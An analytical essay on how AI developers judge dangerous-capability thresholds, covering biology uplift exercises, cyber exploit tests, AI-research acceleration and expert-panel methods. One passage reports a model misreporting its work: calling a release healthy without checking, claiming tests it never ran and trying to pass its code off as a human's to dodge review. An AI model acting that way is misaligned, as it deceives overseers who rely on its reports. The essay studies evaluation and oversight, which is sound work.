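By 2026, Anthropic had made the earlier exception its default. It wrote in the Mythos 5 system card that it would treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities unless it saw compelling evidence to the contrary. Automated scores, red-teaming and the model's strength compared with its predecessors all gave this decision some support. For CB-2, the company still asks whether the evidence shows that a model has reached the threshold. When results are ambiguous, Anthropic therefore tends to treat a model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities.

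The 2026 policy also moved away from treating each threshold as a test that a model passes or fails. Anthropic now publishes periodic risk reports on all its models and their safeguards, and each system card explains how a new model changes the overall assessment. If safeguards already keep a risk low, the company may spend less time determining whether the model has crossed the threshold. This makes sense, because the public is exposed to whatever risk remains after the safeguards. But outsiders will find it harder to tell when Anthropic must act on a promise, especially when the thresholds change too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

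### Mythos 5 near the border

Anthropic decided in June 2026 that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Most of the evidence came from people working with the model.

Biologists on the expert panels described the model as a way to do research faster and more broadly. Two of them rated it as at least comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. The chemists' ratings were higher than the biologists' median and occasionally approached that of a world-leading expert. Several specialists said the model had done work they would otherwise have taken to a consultant.

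The trial in which five mixed teams planned attack scenarios had less alarming results. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but reviewers who tested the plans found critical gaps in every one. All five teams also chose the same broad class of agent. If the model steered them to it, their plans are closer to one piece of evidence than to five, and they fit the complaint that the model rarely comes up with original ideas.

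The strongest sign of CB-2 capabilities came from a harmless exercise in which Anthropic paired six biologists with language-model experts and gave each pair 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on the fungus or on resistance to it, and the other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans, and two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility.

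This result seems directly relevant to CB-2, which is about replacing scarce specialists, but there were only six teams. Three of the 15 possible pairs for the top two places consist only of generalist teams, so if all six teams were equally good, generalists would take both places one time in five. They would take even all of the top three places one time in 20.

By that calculation, the exercise is weak evidence that generalists with the model do better than specialists with it. For CB-2, however, equal performance would be worrying enough. Suppose a specialist team would still beat a generalist team two times in three. In a simple ranking model, generalists would then take the top two places with probability 3/9 × 2/8, or about 8%. The result is 2.4 times as likely if the teams are equal as if the specialists have that edge. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely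 should now put about 71% on equality. This is useful evidence, but it covers only one task.

The exercise also had no teams working without the model, so it didn't measure the gap that Mythos 5 was supposed to have closed. Even without the model, specialists may have had little advantage in a 16-hour planning exercise. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. If that average is right, the pairs worked about 36 times as fast as they otherwise would have. But nobody made the plans without AI, so the estimate depends on how the graders imagined that work.

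### Why Anthropic decided against CB-2

Anthropic's two main reasons were that Mythos 5 was good at recombining published knowledge but seldom produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and that its strategic judgement was poor. It accepted whatever framing the user supplied and gave optimistic timelines that it withdrew when challenged.

Anthropic had evidence on the other side besides the rice exercise. In one automated test, models predicted which altered versions of a harmless virus's shell would assemble correctly. Earlier models did worse when evaluators gave them potentially misleading training data, which Anthropic had taken as a sign of poor judgement, but Mythos 5 stayed accurate. This result suggested that the model's scientific judgement had improved, while the red-teamers still found it poor. Both findings can be true, because ignoring bad data is a much smaller task than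 noticing that a whole plan is misguided.

Anthropic also discounted its strongest results because, in its experience, models do less well in real work than on well-defined tasks, and getting the best science out of them takes expertise and repeated attempts. The laboratory trial supports this, since models that had outscored virologists on written tests did not help more novices finish. But a company could use the same argument to dismiss any test result. To prevent that, Anthropic would have to say how large the discount is.

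The company also could not check whether the model's designs would work, because doing so would have meant building them. It treated this as a further limitation on its verdict. The untested designs might be better or worse than the experts thought.

Although Mythos 5 stayed below the threshold, Anthropic tightened its safeguards. It thought that the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas and could help well-funded expert teams substantially. The public version, Fable 5, therefore got new filters for advanced biology that pass such requests to a weaker model, and vetted researchers could apply for access to Mythos 5. (Anthropic later loosened these filters.)

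Anthropic thus had many of the precautions one might expect from a CB-2 finding in place without having made one, but it kept its existing security controls against theft. It conceded that a determined, sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting at the model's unfiltered biological abilities, though it didn't believe that states were prioritising this. A finding that the model had crossed the threshold would have made that weakness much harder to leave in place.

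### The exercises for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2

Automated tests showed modest gains for Mythos 5.1 over Mythos 5, but biologists who had red-teamed both models rated the new one as equal or worse. Anthropic called the automated tests necessary but not sufficient for a decision about models this capable, and gave considerable weight to the experts' judgement.

Earlier models had invented citations. The experts noticed that Mythos 5.1 almost never did, but that it sometimes misrepresented what a real paper had found. An automatic check that each cited paper exists would give the model a nearly perfect score and miss these errors, because a reader would need to know the field to catch them.

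A second rice exercise had two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored marginally higher overall, which would happen about half the time if all the teams were equally good. The best generalist team still beat one specialist team on every measure, and the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that generalists largely overcome the gap in expertise but specialists keep a modest edge. One specialist insight, which the model had not pointed out, was that several resistance genes acting on connected pathways involve a trade-off.

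Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to red-team the model. The model helped them choose and refine an approach, but reviewers found the resulting plans only marginally feasible. The fellows said they needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers. This suggests that the model amplifies expertise more than it replaces it, at least for people who work with it briefly.

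The red-teaming may have made the model look safer than it is. The red-teamers used an earlier version without refusals, and Anthropic suspects that this version showed some of the weaknesses more strongly than the released model. Anthropic still considered the results relevant because it saw similar weaknesses in the final version, but said its confidence was modestly lower. Since those weaknesses were the main grounds for the verdict, rerunning part of the red-teaming on a more representative version would have been worth the delay.

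For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used new scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. The system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reports that a team with expertise in those viruses wrote the best report. No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders thought reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

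| Model | Scenario | Who did best | Estimated time without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Crop disease | Two generalist teams | 72.5 working days |
| Mythos 5.1 | Crop disease | Specialists, marginally, on average | – |
| Mythos 5.2 | Viruses that infect bacteria; rare-earth metals | A specialist team | 15 working days |

Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 were tested on different tasks, so the fall from 72.5 days to 15 doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 was less useful. For the same reason, the low feasibility scores can't be compared with the rice results. The scores are still the clearest numerical evidence against CB-2, since even specialists using the model could not produce a plan that graders thought likely to work. But the teams had only 16 hours, and an attacker could spend months improving a plan.

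Most participants also said that they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other). That is unsurprising if the work would otherwise take 15 days. It shows that the model saves time, but CB-2 is about whether the model can replace a specialist the team couldn't recruit. A team with a year to spare might still lack that specialist, even if it didn't need the speed.

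### What the critics dispute

An outside review in September accepted that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of CB-2 but objected that the verdict relied too heavily on a few people's judgement. The human-run evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three assessed the chemistry. With so few ratings, the result can depend on which average is used. If "comparable to a knowledgeable expert" means a 3 on Anthropic's scale, the chemists' ratings were 3, 3 and 0. Their median is 3, the level of a specialist consultant, while their mean is 2, the level of an assistant that saves an expert time.

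The same review criticised the absence of an independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. Anthropic did use outsiders. Deloitte had red-teamed Mythos 5, and independent experts graded the rice plans. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the external evaluators of that later model. But someone who runs or grades one exercise doesn't necessarily see the rest of the evidence or endorse the conclusion. An independent assessor would need to see the confidential results and ask follow-up questions, and could then publish a verdict without the dangerous details.

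Mowshowitz, who also accepted the verdict on Mythos 5.2, described Anthropic's method as collecting data and then deciding by "vibes", though he thought it usually led to good decisions. He worries that a series of small improvements will add up to a dangerous model without any single release looking like a turning point.

Anthropic's wording gives some grounds for this worry. It placed Mythos 5 near the border of CB-2 in June, found modest gains in Mythos 5.1, and then found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz saw another modest improvement in Mythos 5.2. If models start near a border, repeated modest improvements would eventually take them across it. Anthropic answers that the gains came in areas where models were already strong, such as speed and breadth, while the disqualifying weaknesses remained. That is a good answer if a lack of original ideas and strategic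 judgement is what holds attackers back, and if the panels would notice when models improved in those areas.

Anthropic's decisions would be easier to judge if it said how much improvement would put a model over the CB-2 threshold. The top rating on its uplift scale, a 4, means rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's, which is close to the definition of CB-2. According to the Mythos 5.1 system card, no expert had yet given a model that rating. Anthropic could commit to a number of 4s that would put a model over the threshold, or at least require an outside review, but it has not. In the rice exercise, generalists outscored world-leading specialists, and the company still decided that the model had not reached CB-2. That was defensible given the small number of teams, but it leaves open what result would be enough.

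The critics' agreement with the verdict is only partly reassuring, because they relied on evidence that Anthropic had selected and summarised, and would probably share any mistake in it. They could only check whether the conclusion followed from the published evidence, and they agreed that it did. It does seem to follow, because the plans had serious gaps and the experts kept finding errors that a team without a specialist might miss. The case for a "no" is weaker than usual for Mythos 5, as Anthropic acknowledged.

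### Cyber attack, where the result checks itself

An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw in software to make it do something its owner didn't intend. Evaluators can place a secret file on an isolated computer and ask a model to break in and copy it. If the model returns the file, the exploit worked, so they don't need an expert to judge whether it would probably work. They can also repeat the test hundreds of times without harming anyone.

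Such tests can reveal jumps so large that no panel has to decide whether the difference is meaningful. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's Cybersecurity Capabilities* (2026), Anthropic described asking models to exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

Scores have kept rising. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of exploit development, but only modestly higher than Mythos Preview. Opus 5.5 then equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card.

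These tests still become saturated. Mythos Preview solved every challenge Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles, and the company concluded that it could no longer learn much about the best models from the collection. Evaluators can find harder tests more easily than in biology, because real software contains undiscovered flaws. A model that finds one cannot have memorised the answer, and evaluators can confirm the flaw by running the attack.

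Deciding how serious a flaw is takes judgement. A bug that crashes a program is usually less dangerous than one that gives an attacker control of the computer, but many cases fall between the two. Anthropic had Mythos Preview rate the severity of the flaws it found and asked professional security contractors to review 198 of its reports. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%.

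That is much closer agreement than peer reviewers usually reach, partly because security specialists have established categories for severity. It may also make the model look better at rating severity than it is. If most of the flaws belonged to the same category, the ratings would often match by chance, and reviewers who saw the model's rating before giving their own might have been swayed by it. Still, the result suggests that people can check severity ratings by looking at the code and trying the attack, which nobody can yet do for a rating of biological uplift.

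Assessing a model's ability to carry out a whole attack takes more judgement than assessing a single exploit. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network with a 32-step attack that it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But the network had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

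In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic reports no indication that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities. A count of successful exploits can't settle whether it can, because someone has to decide what makes an attack new. The count also can't show whether the model will help attackers more than it helps the defenders who use it to find and repair the same flaws.

Scores alone did not decide who got access either. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, but by September it was selling Opus 5.5 to everyone, with filters against misuse. Tests of similar filters on Fable 5 had suggested that they were extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. When Fable 5's filters detected cyber work, they passed it to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performed about as well as that older model on cyber tests. The release therefore depended on measurements of what the model could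 do and how well the filters held, and on a judgement about what failure rate was tolerable.

### Automated AI research and the staff survey

AI research also seems well suited to scoring, because models write code, train smaller models and run experiments on computers, and evaluators can measure whether the results improve. Anthropic used such tasks for years, but by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of them. Anthropic could no longer use the tests to rule out that a model had reached its threshold at the time, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher.

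In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic reported a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. They said it struggled to manage week-long tasks and to understand the organisation's priorities. The survey was useful because these employees worked with the model every day and described problems that a coding test would probably not have revealed.

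It was also a weak basis for a safety decision. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, up to 17% of staff could have held the opposite view, by the exact form of the rule of three. More importantly, they worked for the company whose release depended on the answer. Their estimates of how much the model raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, which suggests they were not all measuring the same thing.

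People can badly misjudge how much AI tools speed up their work. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers did some of their usual tasks with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with the tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between the programmers' estimates and their actual speed is a reason to distrust productivity surveys. METR's complaint that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion was therefore reasonable, even if the conclusion was right.

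For Mythos 5, Anthropic added examples of the model's failures at work. The model reported a software release as healthy without checking properly, said it had tested a piece of work from end to end when it hadn't, and once tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. A senior researcher who did these things would soon lose their job. But the examples show only that the model can't yet replace a senior researcher, and a company whose staff use thousands of unreliable assistants might still do research twice as fast.

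### Measuring the pace of progress

One way to reach the threshold in Anthropic's current policy is for AI to cause a sustained doubling of the rate of AI progress. The company looks for a change of pace by combining many benchmark results into an index and comparing new models with the earlier trend. Mythos 5 was about as far above the trend as Mythos Preview had been, which Anthropic considered inconsistent with progress that kept compounding.

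The index score needs a lot of interpretation. Mythos 5.1 scored 162, with a 95% confidence interval of 158 to 169, so one model's result can't show a small change of pace. A real change could also come from more computing power or more researchers, so someone has to judge how much of it is due to AI. The August risk report still rated this risk as low, but with less confidence than before, because the most concrete tasks were saturated and there were early signs of acceleration.

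Outside testing helped less than someone skimming the system cards might think. METR (2026) examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It had access for ten business days and used five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR wasn't paid. It drafted its summary, Anthropic could edit the draft, and METR approved the final text.

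Anthropic says in its system card that the findings are consistent with its decision that the model had not reached the threshold, but METR says it was not trying to verify claims about any particular threshold in the company's policy. Both statements can be accurate, but being consistent with a decision is much weaker than confirming it, and ten days of testing could not have measured the pace of a whole company's research.

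In November, METR published an estimate based on internal data, which Mowshowitz reports put the acceleration at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also thought that the August risk report had understated the acceleration.

An estimate of 1.9 that might really be 3 can't show whether a model is below a threshold of 2. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected strongly. On 10 November, the day after the model's release, the company stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress after all. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

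The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because the policy counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration. Anthropic treated its most numerical threshold as crossed on the basis of a forecast. Fixing a number in advance gave critics something definite to dispute, which they lack for CB-2, but people still disagreed about how to measure the pace, how much of it to credit to AI and how far to look ahead.

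### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In July 2025, OpenAI made a decision much like Anthropic's, treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and adding safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) combines automated tests that staff can run on many models with slower investigations such as expert red-teaming. An internal safety group then advises the company's leaders, who decide.

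More recently, SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and published the scores, giving outsiders an independent measurement of the model's biological knowledge, which they did not have for Mythos 5.1. The scores didn't show whether the model was dangerous enough to require different safeguards, and OpenAI has no threshold yet for some of its own newer tests. Both companies therefore have scores that they can't translate directly into a decision.

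Google DeepMind gives scores a more formal role. It sets alert thresholds below the capability levels that worry it, so that a high score leads to a closer look. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyber attacks in 2025, but the company judged that the model had not reached the dangerous level. This is a sensible use of a test that can't measure danger precisely, provided the alert comes early enough. But Ho and Berg found that most of the company's biology tests that year were benchmarks, so there may have been less evidence from people to consult when a model passed an alert threshold.

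DeepMind and Anthropic used similar tools to assess automated AI research but reached different answers. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an October 2026 article in Decrypt, reports that DeepMind found AI had not significantly sped up its progress. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen steadily, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The companies may really be progressing at different speeds, but each used its own index, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from the measurements.

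### What makes a domain suit scores

Scores work best where evaluators can safely let a model do the harmful thing itself. A model can break into a test computer in the same way it would break into a real one, and evaluators can check whether it succeeded. In biology, evaluators have to stop at a written plan or a harmless substitute, and an expert has to estimate what would happen beyond that point.

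It also helps if evaluators can repeat a test many times under different conditions. They can run an exploit test 500 times with one model and 500 times with another, but they can't rerun Anthropic's year of research without Claude and compare the results. Automated AI research falls between the other two domains because single tasks are easy to score, but estimating the effect on the whole company takes judgement.

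Each domain has the same split between what tests can check and what requires judgement. Software could check a calculation in a chemical plan as reliably as it checks an exploit, because the calculation has a right answer. But an attack on a hospital's network depends on how quickly staff notice and what they do next, and a test on an undefended network doesn't measure either. Developers can sensibly trust scores for the parts of an attack that they can run and check, but they will have to rely more on judgement the more an attack depends on other people, unfamiliar problems or months of work.

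## Ways of combining scores and judgement

Most developers use both scores and experts, but combine them in different ways. They can use a score to decide whether experts examine a model at all. Experts can turn scores into estimates of risk, and AI systems can grade answers in the experts' place. An outside organisation can also run several kinds of test and weigh the results itself.

### Scores as a trigger

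The cheapest arrangement uses automated tests to decide which models experts should examine. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every model that might plausibly cross a capability threshold undergoes automated tests before release. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI set beforehand as a sign that the model may have become dangerous. If the model stays below these scores, the company's Safety Advisory Group can stop there. Otherwise the group can treat the capability threshold as crossed or order a "deep dive", which may include expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds serve a similar purpose.

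Suppose an automated test flags 95% of dangerous models and 30% of acceptable ones. An expert panel then examines only the flagged models, and flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the acceptable ones. If one model in ten is dangerous, the panel examines about 37% of all models. The two steps together wrongly flag 3% of acceptable models (0.3 × 0.1), compared with 10% for the panel alone. But they catch only 85.5% of dangerous models (0.95 × 0.9), because the panel never sees the ones the test missed.

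Low scores need the most care because they end the assessment. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. A developer that stopped at 10 million tokens could have dismissed a model that needed further testing.

High scores can mislead too, though the mistake is easier to correct. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then read the attempts and found that some had succeeded by exploiting flaws in the test, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A trigger set at 10 hours would have gone off, and the people called in would have discovered that it was a false alarm.

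### When every model passes

The trigger no longer saves any work once every new model scores above it. In the example above, the experts would have to examine all the models, and the error rates would return to those of the panel alone. Anthropic's threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test, the human average of 22.1%, no longer saves work because leading models now score more than twice as much.

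A trigger needs a test that every dangerous model would pass, which limits how hard a replacement test can be. Textbook biology met that condition, but SecureBio's World-Class Biology test doesn't, at least for CB-1, because a model could lack knowledge that only a handful of specialists have and still help a novice make a known weapon. The test might suit CB-2 better, but only if work on novel weapons requires that knowledge, which nobody has shown.

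A developer could instead call in experts whenever a model scores a certain amount higher than the last model they examined. Comparing each model only with the one before it would miss gradual gains. If the trigger were a rise of eight points and each release gained three, no release would ever prompt a review, and small improvements could add up to a dangerous model, as Mowshowitz fears. Comparing each release with the last model examined would prompt a review at the third release. The experts would still need a good way to reach a verdict.

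### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s for questions that nobody can answer by measurement. Experts read the same briefing, and each privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, including the arguments for unusually high or low figures, and the experts revise their estimates over one or more further rounds. This produces a group estimate and a record of the reasoning behind it. Because the first estimates are private and the summary is anonymous, a confident or famous panellist has less influence than in a meeting.

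*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a study in which Malcolm Murray and colleagues used expert panels to estimate risk from benchmark results. For each of five hacking puzzles from Cybench, cybersecurity experts imagined attackers with a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder, and estimated the chance that the attackers would succeed in developing malware. The experts were told to assume a 25% chance without a model.

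Two panels of experts did this. Both gave higher estimates for harder puzzles, but their figures differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Much as with benchmarks, the panels agreed more on how the puzzles ranked than on the estimates themselves. A developer that planned to act when the estimated chance reached 50% might therefore have acted on one panel's advice but not the other's.

Delphi is also slow. A study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, by which time a developer may have released another model. An American assessment of accident risks at five nuclear plants used several hundred experts and took years.

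Lorenz and Fritz tried to speed up the process by replacing the experts with language models playing different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 points of one human panel's on average, closer than the other humans' estimates were. The AI panels also predicted how well other AI systems would do on hacking benchmarks, with average errors of about 4.5 to 6 points for the two strongest models. That is encouraging, but a benchmark score is much easier to check than the chance of a real attack.

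Five AI panellists also count for less than five independent experts. In another of the cybersecurity studies, different roles played by the same model initially differed by 2.4 points, and discussion reduced this to 0.5. The same role played by different models differed by 4.8 points before discussion and 4.4 afterwards. A developer that used its own model for every role would therefore see the agreement within its panel but miss the larger disagreement between models.

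### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, proposed giving more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge how much they know. In his method, experts answer questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Over many questions, 5% of the correct answers should fall below the range, 45% inside it but below the middle estimate, 45% inside it but above the middle estimate, and 5% above the range.

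Cooke measures how far the actual shares, *s*, are from these expected shares, *p*:

D = 2n × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

Here n is the number of questions, and the sum is over the four parts. The expert's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance.

Suppose two biologists answer ten questions each. One true answer falls below Anna's ranges, eight fall inside them (four on each side of her middle estimates) and one falls above. Her D is about 0.9, and her calibration score is 0.83. Ben's ranges are much too narrow. Three true answers fall below them, four fall inside (two on each side of his middle estimates) and three fall above. His D is about 15, and his calibration score is 0.002.

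Cooke multiplies this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges, because otherwise an expert could score well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. If Anna and Ben had the same second score, Anna would get more than 99% of the weight. So the method can give almost no weight to an eminent scientist who is badly overconfident.

In *Cross validation for the Classical Model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies. They set the weights using some of the questions and checked them on the rest. On a measure that combined calibration with narrow ranges, weighting by performance beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, and equal weights were better calibrated on the held-out questions. The choice of weights sometimes makes little difference. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a forecast of sea-level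 rise from melting ice sheets had similar middle estimates for 2050 under both kinds of weighting, at least for the high-warming case.

Finding suitable questions would be the hard part for AI. They could be about the results of uplift trials, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists several. A 2024 experiment with 15 red-team cells found no significant uplift, an OpenAI trial with 100 people found at most a mild effect, and an Anthropic trial with 30 experts found no significant effect. But experts may already know published results like these, and someone who always predicted a small effect would have done well on most of them.

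Forecasts made before a trial ends would avoid the first problem. Parry and colleagues collected such forecasts for the Active Site trial, and the superforecasters' predictions were much closer to the outcome than the virologists'. Weights based on that accuracy would favour the superforecasters, which might improve predictions of the next trial. But superforecasters can't replace virologists in finding mistakes in laboratory plans.

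Evaluators could run a more relevant test by asking red-teamers to predict whether a model's plans for harmless experiments will work, and then carrying the experiments out. They could collect dozens of results this way without waiting years for large trials. They would learn which specialists are good at judging feasibility, though not which can judge how much a model would help someone else.

### AI graders checked against experts

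Because experts' time is scarce, some researchers use AI systems to apply the experts' standards to many more answers. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method. The researchers interview senior specialists about how they assess particular answers and turn their reasoning into written standards. Other specialists use the standards to label sample answers, and engineers adjust the AI grader until its labels match the specialists'.

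Researchers at Forum AI, a firm that builds graders calibrated on experts, tried this on AI-written answers about the news. The calibrated graders judged the quality of an answer's sources much better than leading models without the calibration. However, news reporting is very different from weapons, and the procedure would also reproduce any mistake that the specialists share.

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested 12 commercial models for chemical and biological danger. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, graded the results from 0 to 100. One score measured a model's safeguards by how well it resisted five rounds of increasingly insistent requests. The other measured how usable its harmful answers would be.

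Three specialists in chemical and biological safety graded 50 of the conversations and 50 of the answers without knowing which model had produced them or what grade the AI had given. Their reliability was 0.91 for the conversations and 0.85 for the answers, far above the 0.34 typical of journal reviewers. This may be partly because they all read the same text and used a rubric with four defined parts. They were also grading single conversations and answers, which is easier than rating uplift.

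| What was graded | Experts' average | AI grader's average | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to harmful requests (higher is safer) | 58.7 | 82.5 | 0.78 |
| Usability of harmful answers (higher is worse) | 42.0 | 60.4 | 0.63 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the grader and the experts ranked everything in the same order, and 0 would mean that their rankings were unrelated. The grader's ranking matched the experts' fairly well, but its scores were about 24 points too high for conversations and 18 too high for answers. It therefore made the safeguards look stronger, and the harmful answers look worse, than the experts thought they were.

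This is a serious problem for thresholds. If a developer decided to act when harmful answers scored above 50, the average answer would exceed the threshold on the AI's grades but not on the experts'. Subtracting the average error of 24 points from every score wouldn't solve this, because the error was 17 points for conversations that the grader called safe, 31 for borderline ones and 40 for those it called unsafe. The unsafe conversations, where a mistake matters most, would still score about 16 points too high.

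The experts' scores had the same problem to a lesser degree. Two experts gave the conversations an average score of about 62 or 63, and the third gave them an average of 51. With a limit of 60, the verdict could depend on which expert a developer hired.

A grader that is too strict or too generous can still rank models reliably if it treats them all alike, but GPT-4o-mini did not quite do this. It rated harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT models 7.9 points higher than five other AI graders did on average, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points higher for other companies' models. Since all 12 models' average scores for harmful answers fell within 8.6 points, this bias could easily change their order. The ranking for resistance is more reliable, because the models' scores spanned almost 40 points and the other graders ranked them in nearly the same order.

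Jin and colleagues therefore use the scores to compare models, not to measure absolute risk. A developer could use such a grader to choose which conversations its experts read first, as long as they also read some that the grader rated harmless.

### Independent assessment with several methods

Outside evaluators can use all these kinds of evidence and have less reason to favour a particular answer. SecureBio evaluated GPT-6.2 Astra using written benchmarks, longer tasks with software tools, a test of which biology questions the model refused, and questioning by its own virologists. It got access on 26 October 2026, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

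The model did better than GPT-6 Astra on virology but worse on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio concluded that there had been no distinct jump in capability.

Its most important finding was that, with OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests to help get around DNA suppliers' screening. Earlier models tested in this way had refused all of them. In some cases, the new model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then continued to help, which a count of refusals would not show. OpenAI responded with a version that refused every request. The filters had blocked these requests throughout, but an attacker might find a way around them.

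In this case, outside testing improved the model before the public could use it. But the testing lasted less than three weeks, and SecureBio could not have delayed the release if OpenAI had ignored its findings.

Evaluators have begun to agree on rules for such work. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard it helped develop as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio says it asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, chooses its own methods and reports publicly if its access was insufficient. It also goes beyond the standard by keeping some questions private. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on the private ones, it may have seen the shared ones during training.

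*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist of what developers should report about their chemical and biological benchmarks. It was written in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. The checklist includes details such as the number of questions and how far human graders agreed. It also covers what results would show that a model does or doesn't have a dangerous capability, what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong, and whether anyone disagreed about the interpretation. If an answer would be too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

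With this information, readers could tell whether a developer had changed its standard after seeing the scores. But STREAM assesses reporting, not the tests themselves, so a developer could meet every requirement while using a bad benchmark.

### Disagreements over the right mix

People who want more automated testing point to the speed of releases. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needs tests that can keep up. But running a test more often doesn't make it a better proxy for danger, and the Active Site trial suggests that virology scores can be a poor one. OpenAI plans to keep doing expert-led deep dives to check the automated tests. This is reasonable if the deep dives are frequent enough to show when a test has stopped tracking the danger, and if the company then replaces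 the test.

Others want more experts because they notice things that scores don't show. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the trial in which novices answered biology questions, warn that even experts are losing the ability to evaluate models reliably. A specialist who scores half as much as a model on a virology test may struggle to judge the model's best work. But finding an error can take less skill than solving the problem. The chemists who tested Mythos 5, for example, found wrong quantities by recalculating them. This argument for using experts will become weaker as models make fewer and subtler mistakes.

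The argument for fixing decision rules in advance is that companies have promised little so far. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve developers' policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On 65 criteria, the median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own policy, but a policy that only commits the developer to consider a step is hard to violate.

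A developer could game a fixed rule by training a model on questions similar to the test, releasing a version that scores just below the limit, or setting the limit where no model will reach it. Keeping the test questions secret makes it harder to train for them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, an outside evaluator, tested Google's Gemini with questions that Google never saw. The method also kept Google's model confidential, although AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the process. Secret questions don't fix a badly chosen limit, so outsiders would need a say in setting it.

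A fixed rule can also be wrong about a case that nobody foresaw, as in Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a professor will go to the cinema when he has just broken his leg. Developers could allow for such cases by adding safeguards freely but requiring an outsider's approval to omit any that the rule requires. They could also publish how often they made each kind of exception, so that others could see whether the exceptions all went the same way.

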